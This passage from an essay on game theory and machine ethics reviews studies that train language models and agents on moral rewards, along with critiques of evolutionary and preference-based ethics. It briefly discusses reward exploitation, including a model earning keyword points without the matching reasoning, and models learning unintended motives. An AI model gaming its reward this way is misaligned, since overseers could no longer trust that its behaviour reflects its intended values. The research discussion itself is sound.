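Omissions are harder. In a case that Fullhart takes from David Estlund, two doctors, Slice and Patch, can save a patient only if both come to the hospital. Each stays at home with a child who has bad but not life-threatening flu, and each knows that the other will do the same. If only one came, he would raise the patient's hopes and make her death worse. Fullhart therefore thinks that each doctor is right to stay at home, given what the other will do. But he blames both, because each would have stayed at home even if the other had come.

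A record of what the doctors did cannot support this last judgment, because a doctor who would gladly have operated with a willing colleague would also have stayed at home without one. With a program, a tester can rerun the case with a partner that does come and see whether the program still stays away.

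## What AI systems learn from moral payoffs

Danielson's agents cooperated because a programmer had written the rule they followed. Many AI systems acquire their rules through training instead. In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward, and a training program keeps adjusting the system so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The designer can use a game as the training environment and base the reward on a moral theory.

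Such training can fail in three ways. The reward may be wrong, so that a system that gets the full reward still acts badly. The system may act well only in situations that resemble its training. Or it may do the right thing for a reason the designer did not intend, which nobody notices until that reason leads it to do something else.

### Turning a moral theory into a reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote rewards for several moral theories. Their utilitarian agent gets

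*R* = own payoff + opponent's payoff,

and their deontological agent gets

*R* = −*ξ* if it defects after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise,

where *ξ* is 5. Two other agents represent virtues. The "equality" agent gets 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum, and the "kindness" agent gets 5 whenever it cooperates. The table applies these rewards to Claudia, using the traders' original payoffs.

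| Claudia's reward | Both perform | Only Claudia performs | Only Laura performs | Both break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Utilitarian** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Equality** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Kindness** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Deontological, if Laura performed last time** | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| **Deontological, if Laura broke last time** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equality reward is wrong on almost any moral view. It is the same whether both traders keep their promises or both break them, so Claudia can earn the full reward while each trader gets 1 instead of 2.

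The 2023 simulations paired these agents, along with a selfish agent and one that combined the two virtues, in three repeated games of 10,000 rounds each. Every agent kept an estimate of the reward each action would bring after each combination of previous moves. It acted at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate. The researchers scored each pair by its total payoff, how equal the two payoffs were, and the lower of the two. The total is also the utilitarian reward, so a high total for two utilitarian agents shows that they learned to earn that reward but doesn't show that it was the right one. The researchers later studied mixed populations of learners in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*.

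### One forbidden act

The deontological reward penalizes only one act, defecting against a player who has just cooperated. It captures something that payoffs attached to outcomes miss, because it depends on what the other player did earlier, as loyalty does in the trust game. An agent trained on this reward alone gets nothing from the game's own payoffs, so it has no incentive to break the rule for gain.

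The reward still leaves out most of deontology. It is the same whether or not the players promised each other anything. It permits any response to a defection, so forgiving and retaliating count as equally good. It also doesn't account for effects on people outside the game. If two sellers have agreed to keep prices high, it penalizes one for cutting her price after the other has kept to the agreement, even though the cut helps their customers.

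These agents also add up the rewards they expect later. Unless they gave the future little weight, they would betray one partner now to avoid betraying five later. Most believers in constraints reject that trade-off, but none of the three games offers it. The rule is better described as conditional cooperation, one norm that a deontologist might accept.

### Training a language model on the same rewards

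In 2025 the same three researchers used similar rewards to *fine-tune* Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a particular task. The model received a payoff table and the players' previous moves, then output "action1" to cooperate or "action2" to defect. The neutral labels made the model less likely to repeat what it had learned about the prisoner's dilemma in its earlier training. Its main opponents were a program that played tit-for-tat and a second copy of the model that was also learning.

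Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and the other player got 0. Against tit-for-tat, the model learned to cooperate when its reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. When its only reward was a penalty of 3 for defecting on a cooperator, it almost never did so, and it also learned to cooperate in general, which the reward did not require.

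When the model was rewarded for its own payoff, it learned to defect. This is a poor strategy even for a selfish agent, because constant defection against tit-for-tat earns 1 per round, while constant cooperation earns 3. The model probably learned to defect because training rewarded each answer only for the payoff in that round.

A fourth version combined the model's own payoff with the betrayal penalty. It cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting on cooperators. Because the penalty was finite, a large enough gain from betrayal would outweigh it.

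The researchers also tested whether moral training could undo selfish training. They rewarded the model for its own payoff during the first half of training and switched to a moral reward for the second half. It cooperated more after the switch, though less than models trained only on moral rewards. In later tests, it played similarly to those models.

Those tests used four other games, new labels for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The rule against betrayal carried over well, but the utilitarian reward did not, because the model cooperated almost regardless of the game. In one game, each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and 0 if their choices differ. Against a random opponent, the two players' combined payoff averages 4 if the model defects and 1 if it cooperates, so a utilitarian should defect. The model had learned to cooperate instead of maximizing the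 total because it was trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating does both.

Some of what the model learned was tied to particular labels. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, each model kept giving the label it had learned, so the selfish model appeared very moral and the others appeared worse. In another test, the model had to choose between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone. Without a payoff table, its choices were closer to random, though they still leaned toward what it had been trained to do.

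### Training GPT-4o to be selfish or Kantian

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on worked solutions instead of with rewards. One version imitated *homo economicus*, who cares only about her own payoff, and the other imitated *homo moralis* with a degree of morality of ½. Each version was trained on 400 examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player sees the other's move before choosing. Each example set out the calculation and the best strategy.

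The researchers then tested both versions on that game, on a trust game and on an *ultimatum game*. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the other can reject an unequal one, leaving both with little. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with 112 participants.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | *Homo economicus* version | *Homo moralis* version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
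| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trusts the other with money | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The two versions differ most in how they respond to cooperation, which the training covered directly. Elsewhere their behaviour fits their labels less well. The selfish version returned money in 55% of trust games, although keeping it always paid more. In the most unequal ultimatum game, accepting pays 15 and rejecting pays 10, so a selfish player should accept. Lu and colleagues say a Kantian player accepts any offer. The selfish version never accepted this offer and the moral version accepted it 2% of the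 time, compared with 54% for GPT-4o before this training.

The selfish version also made mistakes in the game it was trained on. In one case, based on its own estimates of what the other player would do, its expected payoff was about 50 for defecting first and 27.5 for cooperating first, yet it always cooperated. The researchers suspect that cooperation was the best first move in too many of the training examples.

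They also estimated the degree of morality that best fits each model's choices. It was 0.05 for the original GPT-4o and 0.41 for the moral version, close to the intended 0.5. The selfish version scored 0.17, further from its intended 0 than the original model was. The starting model also matters, since OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini behaved almost exactly like *homo economicus* without any such training.

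### The Kantian model and the self-driving car

Lu and colleagues also gave the models questions from the 2016 surveys about self-driving cars. When a car had to kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, the selfish version, the moral version and the original GPT-4o always judged that the car should swerve and kill the passenger, whether the passenger was the model itself or someone else.

Although the *homo moralis* reward is labeled Kantian, its formula contains no constraint against sacrificing one person for many. A designer who wants a machine that never sacrifices anyone would need a different reward.

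But the answers are weak evidence of what the model learned from the training, since GPT-4o gave the same answers without it. Lu and colleagues caution that OpenAI's earlier safety training may explain them. Swerving is also a mild test of a constraint, because many people who reject consequentialism think it is permissible to turn a trolley. The footbridge case or Transplant would be a more revealing test.

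The versions did differ in their answers to questions about buying a car. The prompts described the model riding with a coworker or a family member while twenty pedestrians were in danger, and the model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to buy each kind of car.

| Car and companion | People | GPT-4o | *Homo economicus* version | *Homo moralis* version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
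| Saves the most lives, family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish version's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But the buyer's own life is at risk in both cases, so a selfish buyer should want the protective car each time. The selfish version instead rated that car 1 and 0. The moral version's steady ratings fit a rule that treats everyone alike, but GPT-4o's ratings were nearly as steady before the training.

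### Low prices for an unclear reason

In the last application, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, was 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged the models to explore and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices in the final 20 rounds of three runs.

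| Sellers | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt encouraging competition |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o models | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two *homo economicus* versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two *homo moralis* versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral version charged least under both prompts. Lu and colleagues regard its price, which was below the competitive level, as consistent with Kantian preferences. But the formula implies a price above that level, because it leaves out customers' gains from lower prices, and two sellers who charge the same price earn most at the monopoly price. With the experiment's demand curve, two sellers with a degree of morality of ½ would each charge about 1.71 in equilibrium, well above the competitive price.

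The model behaved better than it would have by following its training objective, and nobody has identified why. It may have learned a general habit of being considerate, or its training on step-by-step calculation may have changed how it responded to the prompts. The result could also be chance, since there were only three runs. A company that relied on this model to avoid collusion would be depending on a tendency that it did not design and that could disappear if it trained the model to follow the formula more accurately.

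### Ranking norms

None of these payoffs records who caused a death. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lets a designer add such facts as separate norms and rank them. A norm can concern an action, an outcome, the number of victims or whether the agent caused a harm. The agent is tested in 98 small simulated worlds based on trolley problems, where it walks around, pulls levers and pushes people.

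In one world, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with three people, or push one person in front of it. The table shows scores calculated with the benchmark's formula for two rankings of the norms, with a weight of 200 for the higher norm and 1 for the lower. The best possible score is 1.

| Action | Avoiding personal harm ranks higher | Minimizing deaths ranks higher |
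|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (five die) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switch (three die) | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push (one dies) | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The first ranking expresses a constraint that neither the betrayal penalty nor *homo moralis* contains. The formula divides deaths by the largest possible number of deaths, so no number of lives saved can justify an action that is certain to push someone. But saving everyone can outweigh a chance of pushing someone if that chance is below 0.5%, so the weights only approximate a lexical penalty. The weights also give the lower norm so little effect on the score that an agent loses only 0.002 for letting five people die when it could have saved two of them.

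Rosen and colleagues compared several training methods, and one did best in every world they reported. It subtracts a penalty for broken norms from the agent's reward for reaching its destination. In a world where the agent could sacrifice itself, this method scored 0.996, while an agent trained only to reach its destination scored 0.192. But an agent that moved at random scored 0.955 in the same world, so an agent can score high by rarely doing the worst thing. These results show how well agents learn a ranking in trolley worlds, but they don't show whether agents would follow it anywhere else.

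The designer still has to supply the moral distinctions. The norm against personal harm applies to any push that causes harm, whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent tragic dilemmas in which two norms have equal force.

### Training on written moral reasoning

A written description can mention consent, surrender or a promise without a separate norm for each. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model on such descriptions. They argue that earlier work stayed too close to games, and that its test games were so similar to the training games that success showed little generalization.

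In one study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was given 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, each with two options. It reasoned through every dilemma from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-based perspective and chose an option each time. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Claude's utilitarian answer was to kill him, and its other two answers were to refuse.

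An and Du then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each theory. The model gained 3 points for choosing the option that Claude had picked, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also gained 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2. Keywords cannot make the wrong choice score higher than the right one, because a matching choice earns at least 3 points and a mismatched one at most 1. But the model earns the keyword points whether or not the reasoning they appear in led to the choice, so it could learn to write about duty while choosing for some other reason.

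The test used 50 new dilemmas and a prompt that mentioned no theory. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training and then fell, while training on virtue did not raise the score above its starting value of 0.586. These scores compare how well a model's choices fit the three theories and always add up to 1, so 0.964 does not mean that 96% of the choices matched. An and Du report the best score reached at any point in training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas, which makes the method look better than it would on a fresh set.

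Even so, this is broader transfer than from one payoff table to another, because the new dilemmas involved different people and moral problems. But the new dilemmas had the same two-option format, and Claude labelled them too. If Claude misunderstands deontology, the reward is wrong, and a model that repeats the mistake on a new dilemma scores higher.

### Testing whether a disposition lasts

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that designers should aim for stable dispositions instead of obedience to rules or high rewards. They would test for such dispositions by changing an agent's partners and incentives and checking whether its good behaviour persists. Current models often behave inconsistently even between standard games. In MoralSim, Backmann and colleagues found that every model they tested cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the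 public goods game.

One method that Ghasemi and Crowley discuss gives an agent a template of virtuous behaviour and penalizes it for departing from the template. In a simulation inspired by the border-control game *Papers, Please*, a larger penalty made the agent choose the honest action more often. The method may make behaviour more stable, but the designer has to know what a virtuous agent would do before writing the template.

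Ghasemi and Crowley also object that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages systems to exploit its flaws. They would keep a separate score for each value, but ask whether training must eventually combine the scores into one number. MoralityGym's most successful method combined them.

Changing partners and incentives is a good way to find narrow learning, such as the Gemma model's habit of cooperating when defection would help both players. It cannot reveal a wrong reward, because an agent that reliably equalizes payoffs will pass every test of stability. To find out whether a model acts for an unintended reason, a tester needs a case where the possible reasons would lead to different acts. For the pricing models, this could be a market for a heavily polluting fuel, where low prices harm people who buy nothing. A model that priced low out of concern for everyone affected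 should charge more there, while one that had only learned to favour low prices would not.

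## Moral assumptions a designer accepts by using a game

Testing can show that a trained system does what its game rewards, and sometimes why, but not that the game's solution was the right thing to do. A designer who turns that solution into an instruction adds moral premises of her own. Some of these premises are built into the mathematics, while others are only habits among modellers and are easier to drop.

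### From stable behaviour to right behaviour

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members copy whatever strategy is doing well. In a standard example, two people share 10 units of cake. Each demands 3, 5 or 7 units, and both get nothing if the demands total more than 10. Volkov (2026) reports in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* that most starting populations end up with everyone demanding 5, which many people would call fair.

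Other populations end up divided. Suppose 3/7 of people demand 3 and the rest demand 7. The modest ones always get 3, and the greedy ones average 7 × 3/7 = 3. Anyone who demanded 5 would average only 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1, so nobody would copy them. This population is also stable, although its members average 3 when they could all have had 5. If stability made behaviour right, both populations would be acting rightly.

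In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), the economist Ken Binmore argues that fairness evolved because people who live together need a way to choose among many possible equilibria. In his theory, they settle on the deal they would have made behind a veil of ignorance. Binmore denies that anyone has a natural duty to keep such deals. He defends using the same device for large social questions on "entirely pragmatic" grounds, arguing that people may as well use a tool that evolution has supplied.

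Binmore's rule divides each person's gain by a number for that person's social worth and makes the results equal. *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* (Ślepowroński, 2025) repeats an example in which Adam and Eve choose one of ten places to meet. If they don't meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows their gains over those amounts at three of the places, and how much greater Adam's worth must be than Eve's for the rule to select each place.

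| Place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Adam's worth ÷ Eve's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 2.25 |

Binmore thinks culture determines these measures of worth. He expects them to shift over time until the fair outcome matches Nash's bargaining solution, which is place 7 here (30 × 20 is the largest product). On this view, people will eventually see the outcome that bargaining power would have produced as fair. Ślepowroński objects that an outcome weighted in this way may have little to do with equality. A program that learned people's worth from how others treat them would reproduce the existing hierarchy.

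In *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, the philosopher Karl Widerquist (2009) raises a more basic objection. He reads Binmore as holding that justice is whatever the prevailing social contract requires. This works for traffic rules, since driving on the right was wrong in Sweden until the country changed sides in 1967, but it also implies that a slave who tries to escape acts immorally. Binmore answers that people may campaign for any reform simply because they like it, but this doesn't help a designer decide whether a machine should report the slave's escape.

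Lahno (2006), in *Making Sense of Categorical Imperatives*, agrees with much of Binmore's explanation but denies that it justifies anything directly, just as hatred can explain a murder without justifying it. Lahno also thinks that the explanation, if correct, undermines Binmore's view that "only hypothetical imperatives make any sense", that is, commands that tell people how to get what they want. In David Hume's account, which Binmore's resembles, people first kept promises because they benefited from being trusted, then came to feel bound by promises even when they would benefit from breaking them. Moral practice therefore contains commands that hold whatever a person wants, and a machine that kept promises only for gain would not be following that practice.

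Other critics doubt that evolutionary models explain morality at all. As Volkov reports, Justin D'Arms and Philip Kitcher complained that the models explain behaviour but leave out guilt and resentment. J. McKenzie Alexander, who built many such models, concluded that they could never show why people "really punish", because the same model fits beings who punish without any moral feeling.

Volkov replies by first specifying what morality is, using *emotionism*, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Many psychologists describe an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do, and a program can represent both. Volkov's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Some agents have a simple form of anger. In one version, a betrayed agent loses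 a further 1 in distress. It may then give up 0.5 to punish the betrayer, which takes 2 from the betrayer and gives the punisher satisfaction worth 2. A punished betrayer therefore gets 2, less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating.

In some of the simulations, angry agents who defect survive. Volkov counts them as moral because they have the emotion, regardless of how they act. This defence answers Alexander's objection if emotionism is true and if an emotion matters for its effect on choice rather than for how it feels. Volkov admits that the sketch is a very poor model of anger and says the approach explains morality rather than prescribing it. A designer who wants a machine to keep its promises can't rely on a definition that counts agents who habitually defect as moral.

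Game theory alone does not show that a stable rule is right. Some philosophers defend the inference from stability to rightness. Curry, for example, argues that no version of the "naturalistic fallacy" rules out an evolutionary ethics in Hume's tradition. But a designer does not need this inference to use a game. Widerquist thinks Binmore's best point is that a social contract must be stable to last, and that many contracts are stable. A designer can choose a rule on moral grounds and then use a game to check whether people would keep to it.

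### Whether preferences deserve to be satisfied

Game theorists need to know what players prefer to predict what they will do, but they don't have to believe that satisfying those preferences is good. Welfarists who measure welfare by preferences do believe this, and a designer who sets payoffs by asking people what they want accepts it in practice.

People sometimes adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes an Indian woman named Vasanti who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with and not a violation of her rights. A program that negotiated for her using the preferences she had then would have asked for very little. Nussbaum concludes that satisfying such preferences doesn't make a person's life go well.

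Preferences can also rest on mistakes, as when someone wants to drink water that she doesn't know is poisoned. The usual remedy is to count what people would want if they knew the facts. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes actual from informed preferences, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists may rely on the informed kind. This remedy works for the poisoned water but less well for Vasanti, who knew what was happening to her and lacked the idea that she had a right against it. If being informed includes having correct views about one's rights, the designer needs a theory of rights before she can identify anyone's informed preferences.

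Malicious preferences raise a different problem. Suppose one flatmate gains 3 units of utility when the other shivers, and the one shivering loses 2. A program that maximizes total utility would turn the heating off. Chang, in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses "laundering" preferences, or removing objectionable ones before counting the rest. But it is hard to decide which preferences are objectionable. A filter that removed every preference about other people would exclude the flatmate's spite, but it would also exclude a parent's wish that her child be warm.

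A welfarist can count the spiteful pleasure in the sum and still condemn the flatmate. Ng (1990) limits welfarism to judging consequences and lets motives be judged separately. Condemning the motive doesn't change the sum, though, so the heating stays off. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita thinks Harsanyi's welfarism is a very defective morality and looks for a way to compare people's lives that doesn't depend on their preferences.

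Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a similar case about machines in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences do not capture the full content of human values, and that the theory of rational choice doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated. A hospital triage program, for instance, would consider need and chance of recovery and ignore how badly each patient wants to be first. The designer could still use a game, with payoffs that measure how well an outcome meets the standard. But the negotiation over the standard would need fair starting terms, which bargaining models take as given.

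### Values that no single scale can rank

Standard game theory assumes that a player can rank any two outcomes or find them equally good, because it represents each payoff as a single number.

Some choices seem to lack such a ranking. Suppose a doctor can save one patient's sight or another's ability to walk, and judges neither result better. If the results were equally good, a small bonus, such as one day less in hospital for the first patient, would break the tie. Many people would say it doesn't. If they are right, the results are *incomparable* rather than equal. A program with single-number payoffs can't represent this, so if it ranks neither result higher, it will let a day in hospital decide between sight and walking.

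The main defence of complete rankings is that an agent without one can make a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. It might swap sight plus the extra day for walking, since neither is better, and then swap walking for sight without the extra day. But the agent can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing to swap for anything worse than that.

Mathematicians have worked on alternatives for decades. Lloyd Shapley studied games with several payoffs per player in 1959, and Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without complete rankings in 1962. A machine that used these ideas would discard any option that is worse than another in every respect and leave the choice among the rest to a person or a lottery. It would settle fewer cases itself, and the number would fall as it kept more values separate.

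Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that when two obligations conflict, the one a person fails to meet does not disappear, even if she chose correctly. A doctor who rightly treats one patient may still owe the other an explanation, or the next free bed. Philosophers call what is still owed a *moral remainder*. A program that only looks for the highest payoff stops once it finds it, without checking whether anything is still owed. The designer can add later moves to the game tree, such as apologizing or making amends, but she must already know that they are owed.

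### Players who cannot choose their motives

In a standard game, players choose actions but not payoffs. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025), in *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, object that this rules out moral agency. On a broadly Kantian view, an act is moral only if the agent chose the principle behind it. A player whose concern for others is fixed before the game starts never decides whether to be moral.

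They replace each strategy with a pair consisting of an action and a moral principle for evaluating outcomes. Claudia could perform as an egoist, perform as a universalizer, break as an egoist or break as a universalizer, and her payoff would depend on which pairs both traders chose. In one of their models, players in a prisoner's dilemma choose between empathy and selfishness. At equilibrium, players mix the two, cooperating more when the stakes are high and less when the temptation to defect is strong. People behave similarly in experiments, and the model reproduces this pattern without an adjustable parameter for how moral a player is.

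It is less clear whether the model gives the player autonomy, because the modeller still supplies the list of principles and the formula that turns each pair into a payoff, and the player picks whatever scores best. A Kantian who objected to fixed payoffs could also object to the fixed formula.

The objection matters little for most machines. A designer who wants a car to brake for pedestrians has good reason not to let it choose between empathy and selfishness, since it would sometimes choose selfishness. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, says that debates about whether machines could be autonomous or conscious are of no practical use to people who build them. That goes too far in one respect, because fixed motives are safe only in situations the designer foresaw, and a machine that can't evaluate its payoffs can't detect when they no longer make sense. The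 practical substitute is a person who can change the payoffs. Autonomy also matters to anyone who wants to praise or blame the machine itself, but a machine can act acceptably without being autonomous.

### A kidney exchange modelled twice

Before anyone can solve a game, the modeller has to decide who the players are, what they can do and when the game ends. The mathematics works for any of these choices and gives no basis for choosing between them.

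In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors with one another. Suppose Ana and Ben could swap today or wait three months, when two more patients, Cleo and Dan, will join the exchange. Ana could then swap with Cleo, and Ben with Dan, but Cleo and Dan cannot swap with each other. There is a 20% chance that Ben will be too ill for surgery by then, in which case Dan won't get a kidney either. The table gives each patient's chance of a transplant.

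| | Swap today | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 100% | 100% |
| **Ben** | 100% | 80% |
| **Cleo** | 0% | 100% |
| **Dan** | 0% | 80% |

One modeller of a kidney exchange includes only registered patients in the game. Swapping today produces 2 transplants and waiting produces an average of 1.8, so her program swaps. Another modeller includes everyone who will need a kidney within three months. In his game, waiting produces an average of 3.6 transplants, so his program waits. The modellers agree about the medical facts, and both programs maximize the expected number of transplants. Their disagreement is moral, because the first thinks the exchange owes its efforts to the people already in its care, while the second thinks future patients count equally.

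Changing the options can reverse the answer again. Suppose the second modeller lets Ben accept or refuse the delay. If Ben cares only about his own chance of a transplant, then by backward induction he refuses, and the swap goes ahead today. Leaving out Ben's choice amounts to deciding that the exchange is allowed to put him at risk for others without asking him.

Solving only one version is therefore unsafe. A hospital could have the program solve every version that a reasonable person might defend, and let it act on its own only where the solutions agree. Here they don't, so a committee would have to decide what the exchange owes to Ben and to patients it hasn't met.

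### The limits of computation

Stenseke uses the example of a salad bar to explain why a modeller can't avoid such choices by including everyone and everything. If ingredients that taste good separately can taste awful together, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients give more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second. Actions can interact in the same way. Stenseke examines problems drawn from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, finds that most of them are intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

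The conclusion applies to machines that always find the best answer. Most of these results describe the worst case, and many real cases are easier. For example, programs already match donors and patients in working kidney exchanges. The limits apply to rules and logic as well as games, so they are no reason to prefer one of these methods. Because of these limits, any machine facing large problems must simplify them, which can change the verdict.

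Kanwal and colleagues worked through a small example of this. A social network has two extremists, two moderates and a less extreme user who connects them. A program can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce extreme views at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly. The table gives each policy's total score, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Steps the program looks ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
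|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| no limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A program that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, because it doesn't foresee the resentment that will later spread through all of that user's contacts. Looking further ahead takes more computing power. In the simplest version of their formula for computing power, a program with a fixed amount of it that tracks twice as many people and relationships can look only about half as far ahead. Grouping people into categories saves computing power, but if the program puts the extremists and the connector in one category, it can't sanction the extremists alone, however far ahead it looks.

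Kanwal and colleagues measure these errors against total welfare over time, with later effects counting for less. They treat moral rules mainly as a way to shorten the search. Someone who thinks it unjust to punish a user for having the wrong contacts would reject the second policy at once, and would not see the two-step program's mistake as a failure to look far enough ahead.

### Using a game's verdict as evidence

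Conitzer and colleagues suggested a less demanding role for games. A program would learn to judge acts from many cases that people had already judged, each described by a list of features. In kidney allocation, the features might include how urgently a patient needs the kidney and how likely her body is to reject it. The result of applying a moral solution concept would be one more feature. Conitzer and colleagues outlined the program but did not build it.

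The proposal removes the most serious defect of unfaithful models, because a learned judge also takes the other features as input and can distinguish two situations that the game represents identically. For example, the game counts the same number of deaths in Transplant and the trolley case, but a feature for consent or for using someone as a means could lead the judge to different verdicts. Researchers could also use the judge's mistakes to identify what their games omit.

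However, the judge also learns the errors in people's verdicts. Conitzer and colleagues hope that combining many people's judgments will cancel individual mistakes. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice or a misleading description lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues add that a program meant to predict human judgments should reproduce the effects of wording, while one meant to judge coherently may need to avoid them. A designer has to choose between these aims, and decide whose judgments to collect, before collecting data.

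Another problem arises in the cases where a game would be most useful, those with many agents responding to one another. People are poor at predicting the results, so their verdicts may ignore them, and a program trained to match those verdicts would learn to do the same. Designers could reduce this problem by showing the people who label the cases what the game predicts, such as 3.6 transplants if the exchange waits and Ben's likely refusal, but not its verdict. The labelers would then judge the outcome with better information.

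If a model is trained to make moral judgments by adding up weighted features, saving enough lives can outweigh a lack of consent, as it can under a finite penalty. A designer who believes in an absolute constraint would therefore still have to remove the forbidden options before the model compares the rest. Conitzer and colleagues also want people to be able to understand how the model produces its judgments, because moral agents often have to explain why their acts are right. In the kidney case, an inspector could change only Ben's answer from yes to no and see whether the recommendation changes.
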